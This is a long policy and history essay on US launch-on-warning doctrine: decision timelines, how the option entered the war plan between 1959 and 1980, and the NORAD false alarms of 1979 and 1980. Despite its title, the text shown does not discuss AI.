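# Launch on warning: how United States policy has changed, and the risk of false warnings made by AI

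## What launch on warning means and how many minutes it leaves

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles at an attacker after sensors report an attack but before any of the attacker's warheads explode. *U.S. and Russian Generals Call for Reducing the Risk of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) defines it as a strike "based on data from warning sensors", meaning satellites and ground radars. The alternative is to ride out the attack, absorbing the first strike and retaliating with whatever survives. The United States has been able to do either since the Cold War.

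A launch on warning saves missiles that incoming warheads would otherwise destroy in the ground, but it requires the country's leaders to act on sensor reports alone. Starr, Collins and colleagues (2015) point out in *New terminology to help prevent accidental nuclear war* that missiles kept ready for launch let the United States or Russia strike back before any explosion has confirmed that the attack is real. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so much depends on how long a president has to judge the warning. Published estimates range from a few minutes to more than ten.

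### What the terms mean

The Pentagon prefers the phrase "launch under attack", which usually means the same thing as "launch on warning". *New Interactive*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security group, explains the Pentagon's phrase as the option to launch American land-based missiles after enemy missiles have left but before they land. The Canadian Pugwash Group, an association of scientists and others who work for disarmament, proposed separate labels for three successive periods, but conceded that non-military writers say "launch on warning" for the period it labels "launch under attack". *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress had required from the Pentagon, replaced both phrases with "employ before destruction".

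Russian usage causes a more serious confusion. Soviet planners had terms for three kinds of strike. A *vstrechnyy udar* is launched before any enemy warhead lands, which is launch on warning in the American sense. An *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* is launched after the first warheads have exploded, while the rest of the attack is still under way. An *otvetnyy udar* is retaliation after riding out the attack. Writers often translate the middle term as "launch on warning", which hides the fact that this option is safer because explosions have already confirmed the attack is real. Some analysts of Russian doctrine keep the distinction in English. War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, for example, treats launching on warning and launching while an attack is under way as different choices. A 2015 Carnegie Endowment commentary uses "launch-on-warning" for a Russian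 decision made before any missile has struck. Readers who see "launch under attack" in a text about Russia have to check whether it means a launch before or after the first warheads land.

### Why silos create pressure and submarines do not

The United States keeps about 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. The silos cannot move, and Russia knows where they are. A silo missile meets all three conditions under which, according to Chambers and colleagues, a president would face a choice between using a weapon and losing it: warning arrives that the weapon is under threat, it cannot be moved to safety, and there is still time to order a strike with it.

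A submarine on patrol does not need to launch quickly, because at present no adversary has a credible way of finding it, and a crew that did feel threatened could take countermeasures. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the submarine force "can patiently wait for months for direction from higher authority". Bombers sit on known airfields, but with enough warning they can fly elsewhere without attacking. So a president who waits loses few submarine missiles but may lose most of the silo missiles.

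The pressure to launch silo missiles quickly depends on the size of the attack. If an enemy aimed at a handful of silos, hundreds of ICBMs would remain, along with the submarines and bombers, so Chambers and colleagues see little reason to hurry. They think the pressure would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed. They call such a strike extremely unlikely, and only Russia has the weapons to attempt it. Even a massive strike might destroy fewer missiles than planners once feared. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo missiles would probably survive a first strike.

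The argument for keeping the silo missiles ready anyway is that doing so deters an attack. An attacker who felt sure of destroying the ICBMs in the ground might hope to leave the United States with a small force and no choice but to give in. That hope is much weaker if the president, with only minutes to decide, might launch hundreds of warheads before the silos are hit. The argument holds as long as the attacker cannot rule out an early launch, even if no one intends one.

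A second source of pressure is the threat to nuclear command and control, the network of people, sensors, computers and communications through which a president learns of an attack and sends an order. Blair describes this network as acutely vulnerable. A president who expected to die within minutes, or to lose contact with the forces, might feel pushed to give an order while it could still reach them. This pressure would remain even if every silo were empty, because the submarines, which would survive an attack, also need an order to launch.

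### Ability, option, reliance and alert status

Most disputes about American policy turn on four words, and a government can truthfully affirm one of them while denying another.

Ability is a physical matter. A country has the ability to launch on warning if its sensors, communications and missiles are quick enough.

The option to launch on warning exists if US strike plans let a president fire before impact. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how these plans are made. The president issues employment guidance, a classified document that sets objectives. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more specific instructions, and planners at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, turn those into strike options. The options go into the "Black Book" that stays near the president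 at all times.

Relying on launch on warning means planning so that deterrence would fail unless the missiles left before the enemy hit them. Chambers and colleagues report that several successive administrations kept the option but had a policy of not relying on it. The two are compatible because a country can keep the option and still build forces that would survive an attack.

Alert status is how quickly a missile can be launched once the order comes. Silo missiles must be on high alert to be launched on warning, but high alert does not commit anyone to launching them. Submarines at sea are also on alert. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis want presidents to make clear that the submarines are there to give a president time to confirm an attack before responding. They treat the popular phrase "hair trigger" as a judgement about risk rather than a description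 of hardware. STRATCOM rejects the phrase, saying it ignores the safeguards and deliberate steps between an order and a launch.

It is harder to say whether the United States has ever followed non-reliance in practice. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, who headed the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, as saying that official policy assumed the country could accept a first wave of attacks, "yet at the operational level it was never accepted". Butler recalled that the procedures strongly favoured a launch before the first warhead arrived. Chambers and colleagues found that this had since loosened somewhat. The scripts for conferences with the president had become more conversational, and training focused less on a single huge attack. Their interviewees, mostly current and former officials, were anonymous, so an outsider cannot check how far the change went.

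### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives the most detailed public timetable. Bruce Blair was an ICBM launch officer who later became a Princeton researcher and campaigned against launch on warning. Knight-Boyle interviewed General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, about the procedures, but takes several of the timings from Blair, so the two accounts are not independent evidence for the timings. All times below are measured from the launch of a Russian ICBM.

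**Minute 1.** Infrared satellites detect the heat from the rocket's engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. Ground stations pass the data to three main centres: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; STRATCOM, near Omaha; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, usually called the war room.

**By minute 4**, the warning teams must state their confidence that a missile threatens North America as none, medium or high. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how they reach that judgement, based on a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes's institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The teams first pick out a real launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, then work out whether it threatens anything that matters, and then notify the command centres. Officials can adjust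 how sensitive each stage is, but according to the instruction the potential for an anomalous report "can never be eliminated". A system that never missed a launch would raise more false reports. Commanders accept more false reports of short-range missiles in a regional war to gain speed, but a warning of an attack on North America must be unambiguous, though the same satellites serve both purposes. In a fictional scenario that Falcone and colleagues built from open sources, the sergeant at the console has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning and report it.

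In **minutes 4 to 10**, if confidence in the warning is medium or high, officers notify the president and try to bring advisers onto a secure call. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that more senior people normally join the call as the evidence gets stronger. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge would probably bring in the president at once. The STRATCOM commander then describes the threat, the available responses and their consequences, which Blair says are mainly civilian deaths in Russia. Blair allots one minute to this briefing.

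In **minutes 10 to 15**, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight. The main radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, and have a range of about 3,000 miles. They confirm that objects are on the way and let computers refine the predicted impact points.

The military calls this second look dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Sunlight that sets off an infrared detector should not show up on radar, and a radar fault should not cause a satellite to detect a hot plume. Chambers and colleagues describe the practice as a requirement that a warning must meet before the system treats it as a viable threat. In Blair's timetable, however, the satellites report at minute 1 and the radars at minute 10 at the earliest, so a president may already have heard the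 alarm and the options before the second kind of sensor could detect anything. The two accounts are compatible if notifying the president does not count as a final assessment. But confirmation still uses up the same minutes as the decision, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under that pressure could order a launch before the radars report. Coverage is also incomplete. Under the 2011 instruction, as Hayes relates, a type of sensor earned the top rating if it covered at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat might come.

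**From minute 10 to minute 17,** the president deliberates. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first wrote this sole authority into policy in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The law does not require the president to consult anyone, and the Secretary of Defense has no part in confirming the order. Advisers can object if they are on the line, but Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents, including North Korean launches, key advisers often failed to join in time. He also reports that sometimes none joined, which left the president alone with the head of STRATCOM.

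A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase containing the Black Book of strike options. The menu of options is short because Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense to use quickly. STRATCOM can also design a new strike on request, but Knight-Boyle found that only small ones are feasible in a hurry, since lawyers and planners still have to review them. In practice, a president with seven minutes can either choose a printed option or wait.

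**Minutes 17 to 20.** The president names an option. The war room checks the caller's identity against a code on a card known as the "biscuit". This check does not unlock any weapon or establish whether the order is wise or the warning true. The war room then sends the crews an encrypted order of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles.

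**Minutes 20 to 27.** The crews compare the order's codes with those in their safes, enter the plan and turn their keys. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. Two crews are enough to fire them all, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three refused. The missiles then launch over five minutes. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines do not need to fire before the attack arrives, and in Blair's timetable they begin at about minute 35.

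### Two subtractions

The decision window is the flight time left after subtracting the time needed for notification, briefing, sending the order and carrying it out. The first two columns of the table calculate it at the pace of Blair's timetable. The third uses the fastest figure available for each step: notification at minute 4, a 30-second briefing, one minute to send the order and two minutes for the crews to carry it out.

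| Minutes | ICBM from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine | The same, with every step at its fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Detect, assess, notify and brief | −10 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Authenticate and send the order | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Crews check codes and prepare | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Last missile clears its silo | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Left for the president** | **10** | **−5** | **2.5** |

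The ICBM calculation gives a window of ten minutes if the first warhead lands at minute 30, and seven if it lands at minute 27, the early end of Blair's range. Blair's own timetable also gives seven minutes.

The submarine case is alarming because, at the ordinary pace, the last American missiles would leave five minutes after the first warheads had arrived. This assumes a flight time of 15 minutes, which comes from Blair's 2018 article. All the missiles could leave in time only if the president answered immediately, the briefing took half a minute, and nobody asked for anything to be repeated. However, a missile launched within range of a coastal radar can come into view sooner than one from the far side of the Arctic, so the second sensor could detect it before minute 10.

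This second sum is based on the assumption that the warheads arriving at minute 15 are aimed at the silos. An attacker might well aim them at Washington instead and use ICBMs, which would arrive later, against the silos. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time. The silos might then have another quarter of an hour, but the president would not. The important question would be whether the president could be moved, or a successor reached, before the first deadline.

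Newer weapons make the first line of the table less certain. Chambers and colleagues expect advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles to shorten the time available, because current sensors may not give timely warning of them. In 2019 they estimated that a working system for tracking such weapons was many years away. Blair judges that stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection for their entire flight. In that case there would be no warning time, and launch on warning would not help.

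### Why the published figures differ

Much of the disagreement over how long the president has is about when to start counting. Blair's timetable gives the president seven minutes after the briefing ends, or between eight and thirteen minutes from the first call, which comes between minute 4 and minute 9. Knight-Boyle reports an expert estimate of less than ten minutes from notification. Brown and Lewis quote a figure of "at most twelve minutes" from a 2012 commission of the disarmament group Global Zero, which would fit a similar starting point. The Japan Times (2017) gives Blair's figure as at most ten minutes, for an attack by 100 Russian ICBMs that land within half an hour.

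Blair also gave a lower figure of "roughly six minutes" in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. The 2018 article explains how such a figure arises. In some high-threat situations, the STRATCOM briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, after which the president may have to decide in six minutes or less. The figure therefore describes the time the procedure leaves the president, which is not quite the same as the time physically available.

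Estimates also differ in how long they allow for launching the missiles. The calculations above include the time until the last missile leaves. In the 2018 article, Blair wrote that as many as 400 missiles could be out of their silos less than five minutes after the president's order, whereas the 2019 timetable allows ten minutes from the order to the end of the salvo. Using five minutes in the ICBM calculation would give the president fifteen minutes to decide instead of ten. Nobody without access to classified information can say which figure is right, and the difference is nearly as long as some published estimates of the president's decision time.

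The largest estimates cover the time available to the whole system, not just to the president. Falcone and colleagues subtract five minutes for the launch sequence from 30 and get 25, which has to cover detection, assessment and communication as well as the decision. Brown and Lewis get a range of 18 to 28 minutes by subtracting launch times of two minutes for an ICBM and twelve for a submarine missile. The 18-minute figure is a little odd, since a submarine does not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land.

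Estimates as low as two or three minutes apply to a submarine attack. They assume that the submarine fires from close to the coast, that the staff make no mistakes and that the president wants every silo-based missile launched before the first explosion. If only the first missiles need to get away by then, the shortest estimate for a submarine attack rises from two and a half minutes to seven and a half.

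### The president may always wait

The president loses an option when each of these deadlines passes, but is not obliged to use it before then. Chambers and colleagues state that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information, and Knight-Boyle likewise lists waiting for the attack to land among the choices. If the president waits too long to launch the silo missiles, the United States loses those that the attack destroys. It still has its submarines at sea, and the president or a successor can order them to fire if communications still work.

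Blair doubted that a president would feel free to wait. The military itself calls what happens in the conference "jamming" the president, and Blair described the sequence as a prepared script in which everyone expects the answer to be yes. Falcone and colleagues add that a president who declines to fire is also making a decision without knowing whether the warning is true. The Carnegie Endowment commentary argues that no sensible leader would launch at once on a report of one or a few missiles, which leaves the risk of a false warning that looks like a massive attack. Chambers and colleagues think a full-scale launch against a nonexistent threat is extremely improbable, partly because staff correctly identified every past false warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision. Blair's account suggests that this screening has become less reliable. He said that even the worst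 Cold War alarms never reached a president, but that in the decade before 2018 a surge in missile launches around the world led officers, on several occasions, to notify presidents of threats that were still ambiguous.

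## How the United States built the ability, 1959 to 1980

The first American nuclear weapons meant to leave on warning were bombers. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a plan called Positive Control, which Burr (2001) describes in his introduction to *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute. On warning of an attack, the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which also ran the land-based missiles, would fly to set points in the Arctic and circle there until ordered to attack or return. A false warning would do little harm beyond wasted fuel and a few anxious hours, provided that the Soviet Union did not mistake the flight for a strike.

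In July 1960 the Planning Board of the National Security Council doubted that American doctrine would ever permit launching "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system. The board thought it essential to avoid launching them on a false warning, and it wanted a network of sensors that would report actual explosions on American soil.

Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised Eisenhower, was more hopeful. In June 1959 he told the president that sensors that could detect Soviet missiles at launch would give the United States time to fire its own before Soviet warheads destroyed them. Military planners also liked the idea because they thought it wholly unacceptable to absorb a first strike. They would have preferred to hit Soviet forces before those forces could launch, but that required advance intelligence of an attack, which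 they were unlikely to get, so they saw launching on warning as the next best option.

### Radar, solid fuel and infrared

In the early 1960s the United States built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a northern radar network that gave about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack. In November 1961 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, assured a senator that fifteen minutes was enough to assess the warning, convene a conference with the president, send the order and launch. He said that all the bombers on alert, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the Atlas Ds would get off the ground in time. Burr is rightly sceptical, because the first liquid-fuelled missiles could take up to fifteen minutes to launch, which would have used up the entire warning.

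Minuteman removed that obstacle because it burned solid fuel and could stand ready for years. On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Secretary of the Air Force wrote to President Kennedy that the first twenty missiles, once on normal alert, could all be launched in thirty seconds. National Security Archive (2019) papers show that Minuteman's main targets were some 600 Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other installations, which planners wanted to destroy before they could do any harm. This, more than protecting the missiles from attack, was why the Air Force built them to launch quickly.

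The infrared satellites took longer. In August 1962 McNamara refused to deploy the Air Force's early design. He argued that it cost too much, duplicated other systems and mattered less now that the missiles were in hardened silos. According to one witness, when a general argued that the satellites would make launch on warning possible, McNamara replied furiously that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy held office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The story comes from an interview given long afterwards. It is slightly at odds with the 1961 letter, but consistent with McNamara's public opposition to launch on warning later in life.

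A working satellite system, the Defense Support Program, entered service in the early 1970s and roughly doubled the warning time, to nearly thirty minutes for an attack by Soviet ICBMs. It was also expected to produce fewer false alarms. Half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, according to a 1969 White House briefing paper, while the new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. The paper was meant to rebut opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., who had suggested firing on warning as another way to protect the silos. The White House wanted to call that suggestion "dangerous and irresponsible".

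Missile crews were soon rehearsing launch on warning anyway. Blair recalled practising it a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. Falcone and colleagues date the adoption of the posture to 1979, when a specific option entered the war plan, but the ability was several years older.

### The fear for the silos

The ability to launch on warning became an option because American officials worried that a Soviet attack could destroy their ICBMs in their silos. Around 1970 they expected the Soviet Union to fit its largest missile, the SS-9, with several warheads that could each hit a different target. If one missile could destroy several silos, an attacker could use part of its force to destroy nearly all of the American ICBMs and keep the rest in reserve. The Defense Department expected the danger by the mid-1970s, and the intelligence agencies expected it no earlier than the late 1970s. By early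 1980 Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's Secretary of Defense, thought it was imminent. In a budget report quoted in *Insuring Survivability* (1980), he told Congress that planners must assume a surprise attack could destroy the ICBM force "within a very short time".

Paul Nitze, a veteran official and arms negotiator, did so much to publicise this danger that a biography has a chapter called *The Nitze Scenario*. In 1970 Nitze saw three options: acquire a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or abandon land-based missiles and rely on those at sea. He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but thought the United States might be forced into it.

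Analysts at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's main think tank, wrote in 1975 that people were exaggerating the threat of a disarming strike. Others pointed out that submarines could still devastate Soviet cities whatever happened to the silos. As late as September 1981, the Congressional Research Service (1981) listed nine proposals for dealing with the threat to the ICBMs, including recognising that they were invulnerable after all and launching them on warning.

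Supporters of launch on warning wanted the option for deterrence. In 1970 Brown, then a member of the American arms control delegation, argued that being able to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". He wanted the capability but was much less sure about making it a doctrine. Henry Kissinger took a similar position at a National Security Council meeting in December 1975. When Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, objected that launch on warning was accident-prone, Kissinger answered that command arrangements could ensure that no missile was launched without presidential authority. Such arrangements could prevent an unauthorised launch, but not one ordered by a president because of a false warning. Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders mainly wanted to keep Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning,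 and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in the country appearing irrational on the question.

Ambiguity left the Soviet Union to guess whether the United States would launch on warning. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the arms talks of 1970, granted that this uncertainty had some deterrent value but thought it would be riskier still if Moscow came to believe that the United States planned to launch on warning. K. Wayne Smith, a White House analyst, feared that in a crisis the posture could push either side into acting first. The RAND paper recommended building the ability, because no adversary would then dare assume the missiles would stay in their silos, but never announcing it. The Ford administration acted much as the paper advised. When the Air Force proposed to make the ability more credible by firing a test Minuteman from California on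 a signal from a warning satellite, the Deputy Secretary of Defense cancelled the demonstration.

### Into the war plan

Carter ordered a review of nuclear strategy in 1977. In a June 1978 paper for the review, Pentagon analysts accepted that a credible option to launch on warning might strengthen deterrence by leaving Soviet leaders uncertain, but they rejected it as a way of preserving the ICBMs. They wrote that the president and every potential successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly, and that there would have to be a way to pass authority quickly to a survivor if communications with the president failed. They added that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

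In November 1978, Brown sent Carter the results of a companion study (Brown, 1978, *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*). The document is at the origin of the launch-under-attack option, but it contains most of the case against it. According to the study, launch under attack would not solve silo vulnerability, would in many situations "rule out a real choice by the President", and, if relied on, would raise the risk of accidental war. The study still recommended having the option. The silos would become vulnerable in the early 1980s and stay so for years, even if the government moved quickly to base its missiles differently, and Brown regarded the option as a stopgap.

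The study also criticized the existing plans. They contained no option to launch only the ICBMs under attack, and firing those missiles at their assigned targets would kill so many Soviet civilians that it would invite retaliation against American cities. The study therefore proposed a separate package, ready by 1981 or 1982, aimed at military forces, arms production and command posts, with as few civilian deaths as possible. It is doubtful that such a package could have kept civilian deaths low, since many of these targets were near towns.

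An option restricted to Minuteman missiles entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the main nuclear war plan, on 1 October 1979, at least a year ahead of the study's schedule. Some officials had used "launch under attack" to mean waiting until sensors detected a nuclear explosion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff settled the timing in their dictionary of military terms, which placed the launch after warning and "prior to first impact".

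### Odom's four objections

Lieutenant Colonel William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. On 8 October 1979, a week after the new plan took effect, Odom sent Brzezinski a short memo, the White House's *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), urging him to have Brown withdraw the option. Five days earlier, a false report of a submarine missile had woken Odom at four in the morning, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

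The memo's first point was that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. Odom was more troubled by the high probability that an enemy would attack and disable the warning system itself. A president might then have only partial information to act on, or none.

Odom also objected to the choice of targets. Instead of the broad set that Brown's study had recommended, the option aimed at "empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets", and Odom could not see what this would achieve beyond provoking a major Soviet response. His objection holds even if, as Brown believed, the Soviet Union needed only a small part of its force to destroy the American silos. Most Soviet silos would then still be full when the Minutemen launched, but the Soviet Union could fire many of the remaining missiles before the Minutemen arrived. American intelligence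 had told Carter that up to 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes, and a Minuteman would take around half an hour to reach its target.

The third objection was that if a president fired the Minutemen and a few minutes later ordered one of the larger attacks in the plan, the explosions and radiation from the first strike would destroy many of the warheads arriving in the second. Planners call this fratricide. They normally avoid it by timing strikes carefully, but an improvised early launch would upset that timing. Finally, Odom worried that word of the option would leak. The administration professed a policy of controlling escalation, and the news would look like an admission that the United States had fallen behind.

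The advice had no effect. The National Security Archive thinks the memo probably never went beyond Brzezinski's desk, so Brown may not have had to answer it. Brown had already conceded much of what Odom said and decided that the added deterrence justified the option. Including the option in the plan required no new missile, and it gave Soviet planners something to worry about while the government argued over where to put the next one. Most of the objections concerned what would happen if the option were used, while its supporters valued it as a deterrent.

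Even one of Odom's own warnings helped their case. In another memo, *Key Points from Your SAC NORAD Trip*, he told Brzezinski that a small Soviet attack on the command network could leave a surviving president or successor unable to retaliate for days or weeks, perhaps months. That danger was a reason to send any order early.

Under Carter's July 1980 directive on nuclear strategy, launch on warning was still not American policy, but the military was to have pre-planned options for it. The launch-on-warning plan was originally limited, but SAC persuaded Brown that ICBMs alone could not meet its objectives. During the 1980s, planners added bombers and submarine missiles, making it one of the major attacks.

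### Pin-down

A Soviet attack could have kept American missiles in the ground even if the president was willing to launch at once. In 1968, SAC planners worried about an attack they called pin-down, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads high above the Minuteman fields. Missiles in their silos would survive the explosions, but missiles climbing through them would not, so the United States would have to hold its missiles in the ground until the slower Soviet ICBMs arrived to destroy them. The planners thought "fire on warning" was the best military answer, since missiles already launched could not be trapped, but they judged it politically unacceptable.

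McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study by an aerospace company for the American arms control agency, examined whether that answer would be fast enough. Missiles fired from submarines on low, flat trajectories could reach the silos in 10 to 12 minutes. Even with no time allowed for the president to decide, the first Minuteman could not leave until 19 minutes after the attack began, and it would remain vulnerable for about another two and a half minutes.

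Most of the delay came from the launch procedure. The company allowed four minutes to prepare and transmit the order and eleven for the crews to decode it, verify it and fire. Blair later said the eleven-minute figure was out of date and crews needed three minutes at most. With that correction, the first missile leaves at about minute 11, just as the first submarine warheads arrive, and the president still has no time to think. RAND's 1975 estimate, seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reach a safe altitude, gives much the same result.

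But pin-down was also very hard to carry out. The X-rays that do the damage disperse within microseconds, so an attacker has to keep exploding warheads, starting before the first Minuteman can leave and continuing until the ICBMs land. By the study's estimate, a typical base would require two bursts every 50 seconds, or 48 in twenty minutes. To cover all the bases for that long and keep any Minuteman from escaping, a Soviet planner would have needed about 600 submarine missiles stationed within 100 miles of the American coast, even assuming that Minuteman was fragile. The number of warheads required rises with the square of the missile's resistance to radiation, so doubling that resistance would quadruple the number.

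The study also concluded that nobody could mistake so large an attack for an accident, and that explosions over the United States would confirm the warning before any Minuteman was launched. This is true of a real pin-down attack, but it offers no protection against a false report of one. For the missiles to escape, a president would have to respond to such a report before the first explosion was expected. The company dismissed that danger, calling the chance of two different warning systems raising matching false alarms "infinitesimal".

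The command network was a more serious limit than pin-down. In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts examined whether the network could carry out a launch under attack, both in a surprise attack and with American forces already on full alert. With forces on full alert, they found that attacks on the command system would begin 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface, and that no combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. They rated the probability of assured execution "extremely low". Launch under attack had by then been in the war plan for almost two years. The Reagan administration responded by pressing for a better command network.

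## False alarms since 1979 and why none led to a launch

On 9 November 1979, less than six weeks after the option to launch under attack entered the American war plan, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Over the next fifteen years, American and Russian warning systems produced at least three more alarms that people still describe as near misses. Declassified records cover the American alarms almost minute by minute, but the evidence on the Soviet and Russian ones is thinner and comes largely from participants' later accounts.

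The type of conference call that officers convened shows how far up the chain of command each American alarm went. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe three levels of call. A missile display conference links the duty officers at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon war room and an alternate command post in Maryland. A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brings in the president, and nobody had ever convened one when the senators reported in October 1980.

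### November 1979: a test on the live screens

The attack on NORAD's screens was a test scenario that had got into the live warning display. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. Harold Brown's report to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), mentions more than 200 incoming submarine missiles. The system automatically sent the same picture to the other command posts, and the war room convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would run a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

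The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. SAC and the war room received some of the sensor data directly, without waiting for NORAD to process it, and within a minute officers there noticed that the data did not match the display. According to Brown, the conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

Staff were using simulation software to test NORAD's new computers when a simulated attack passed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Many accounts, including *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), instead blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls that story a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could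 not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had already assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of a repeat, even though nobody had yet explained the fault.

The Air Force could have avoided the episode. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force set up a separate test site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a study by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

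It is less certain that American nuclear forces went on alert. Wright and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) both say that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says that the bomber and missile forces were on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear force raised its alert level. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but his statement deserves more weight than later summaries because it was specific and factual, and appeared in a top-secret report written within two weeks of the incident. Bomber crews did start their engines in June 1980, so some writers may have confused the two incidents.

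The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm in the American press and wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The administration replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. He also wrote that such alerts were not rare and that officials handled them with disturbing complacency.

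### June 1980: a circuit that inserted twos

The next fault was in the communications between NORAD and the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A circuit in a communications device began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's Department of Defense report to Carter, traced three incidents to this device.

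The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the alternate command post's showed 9,000. NORAD began to investigate, but nobody took any other action.

The second began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes SAC still ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because aircraft on the ground have very little time to escape an attack. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, a warning of 200 submarine missiles appeared in the Pentagon war room. The duty officer there convened a missile display conference, during which the screen showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed.

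Ten minutes later the duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. As a result, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, although NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. The plane stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position earlier, but according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, the senior watch officer held it on the ground. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

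Hart and Goldwater list three signs that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screen never showed a false missile because its data arrived by another route. This helped NORAD judge the warning correctly, but NORAD also could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

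The length of the incident is hard to explain. NORAD's own chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, shows that the command assessed the information as false about nine minutes before the threat assessment conference began. The senators say the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) calls this explanation "way too generous", and it does seem odd to reassure people with a procedure that launches aircraft.

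On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as before, in the hope of reproducing it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the war room's showed six missiles, and the alternate command post's showed 2,020. New software meant to catch the error failed. NORAD rejected the warning within about four minutes. SAC had again sent its crews to their aircraft, and it kept the alert going for 17 minutes, although the false alarm three days earlier had shown that the screens could display missiles that did not exist.

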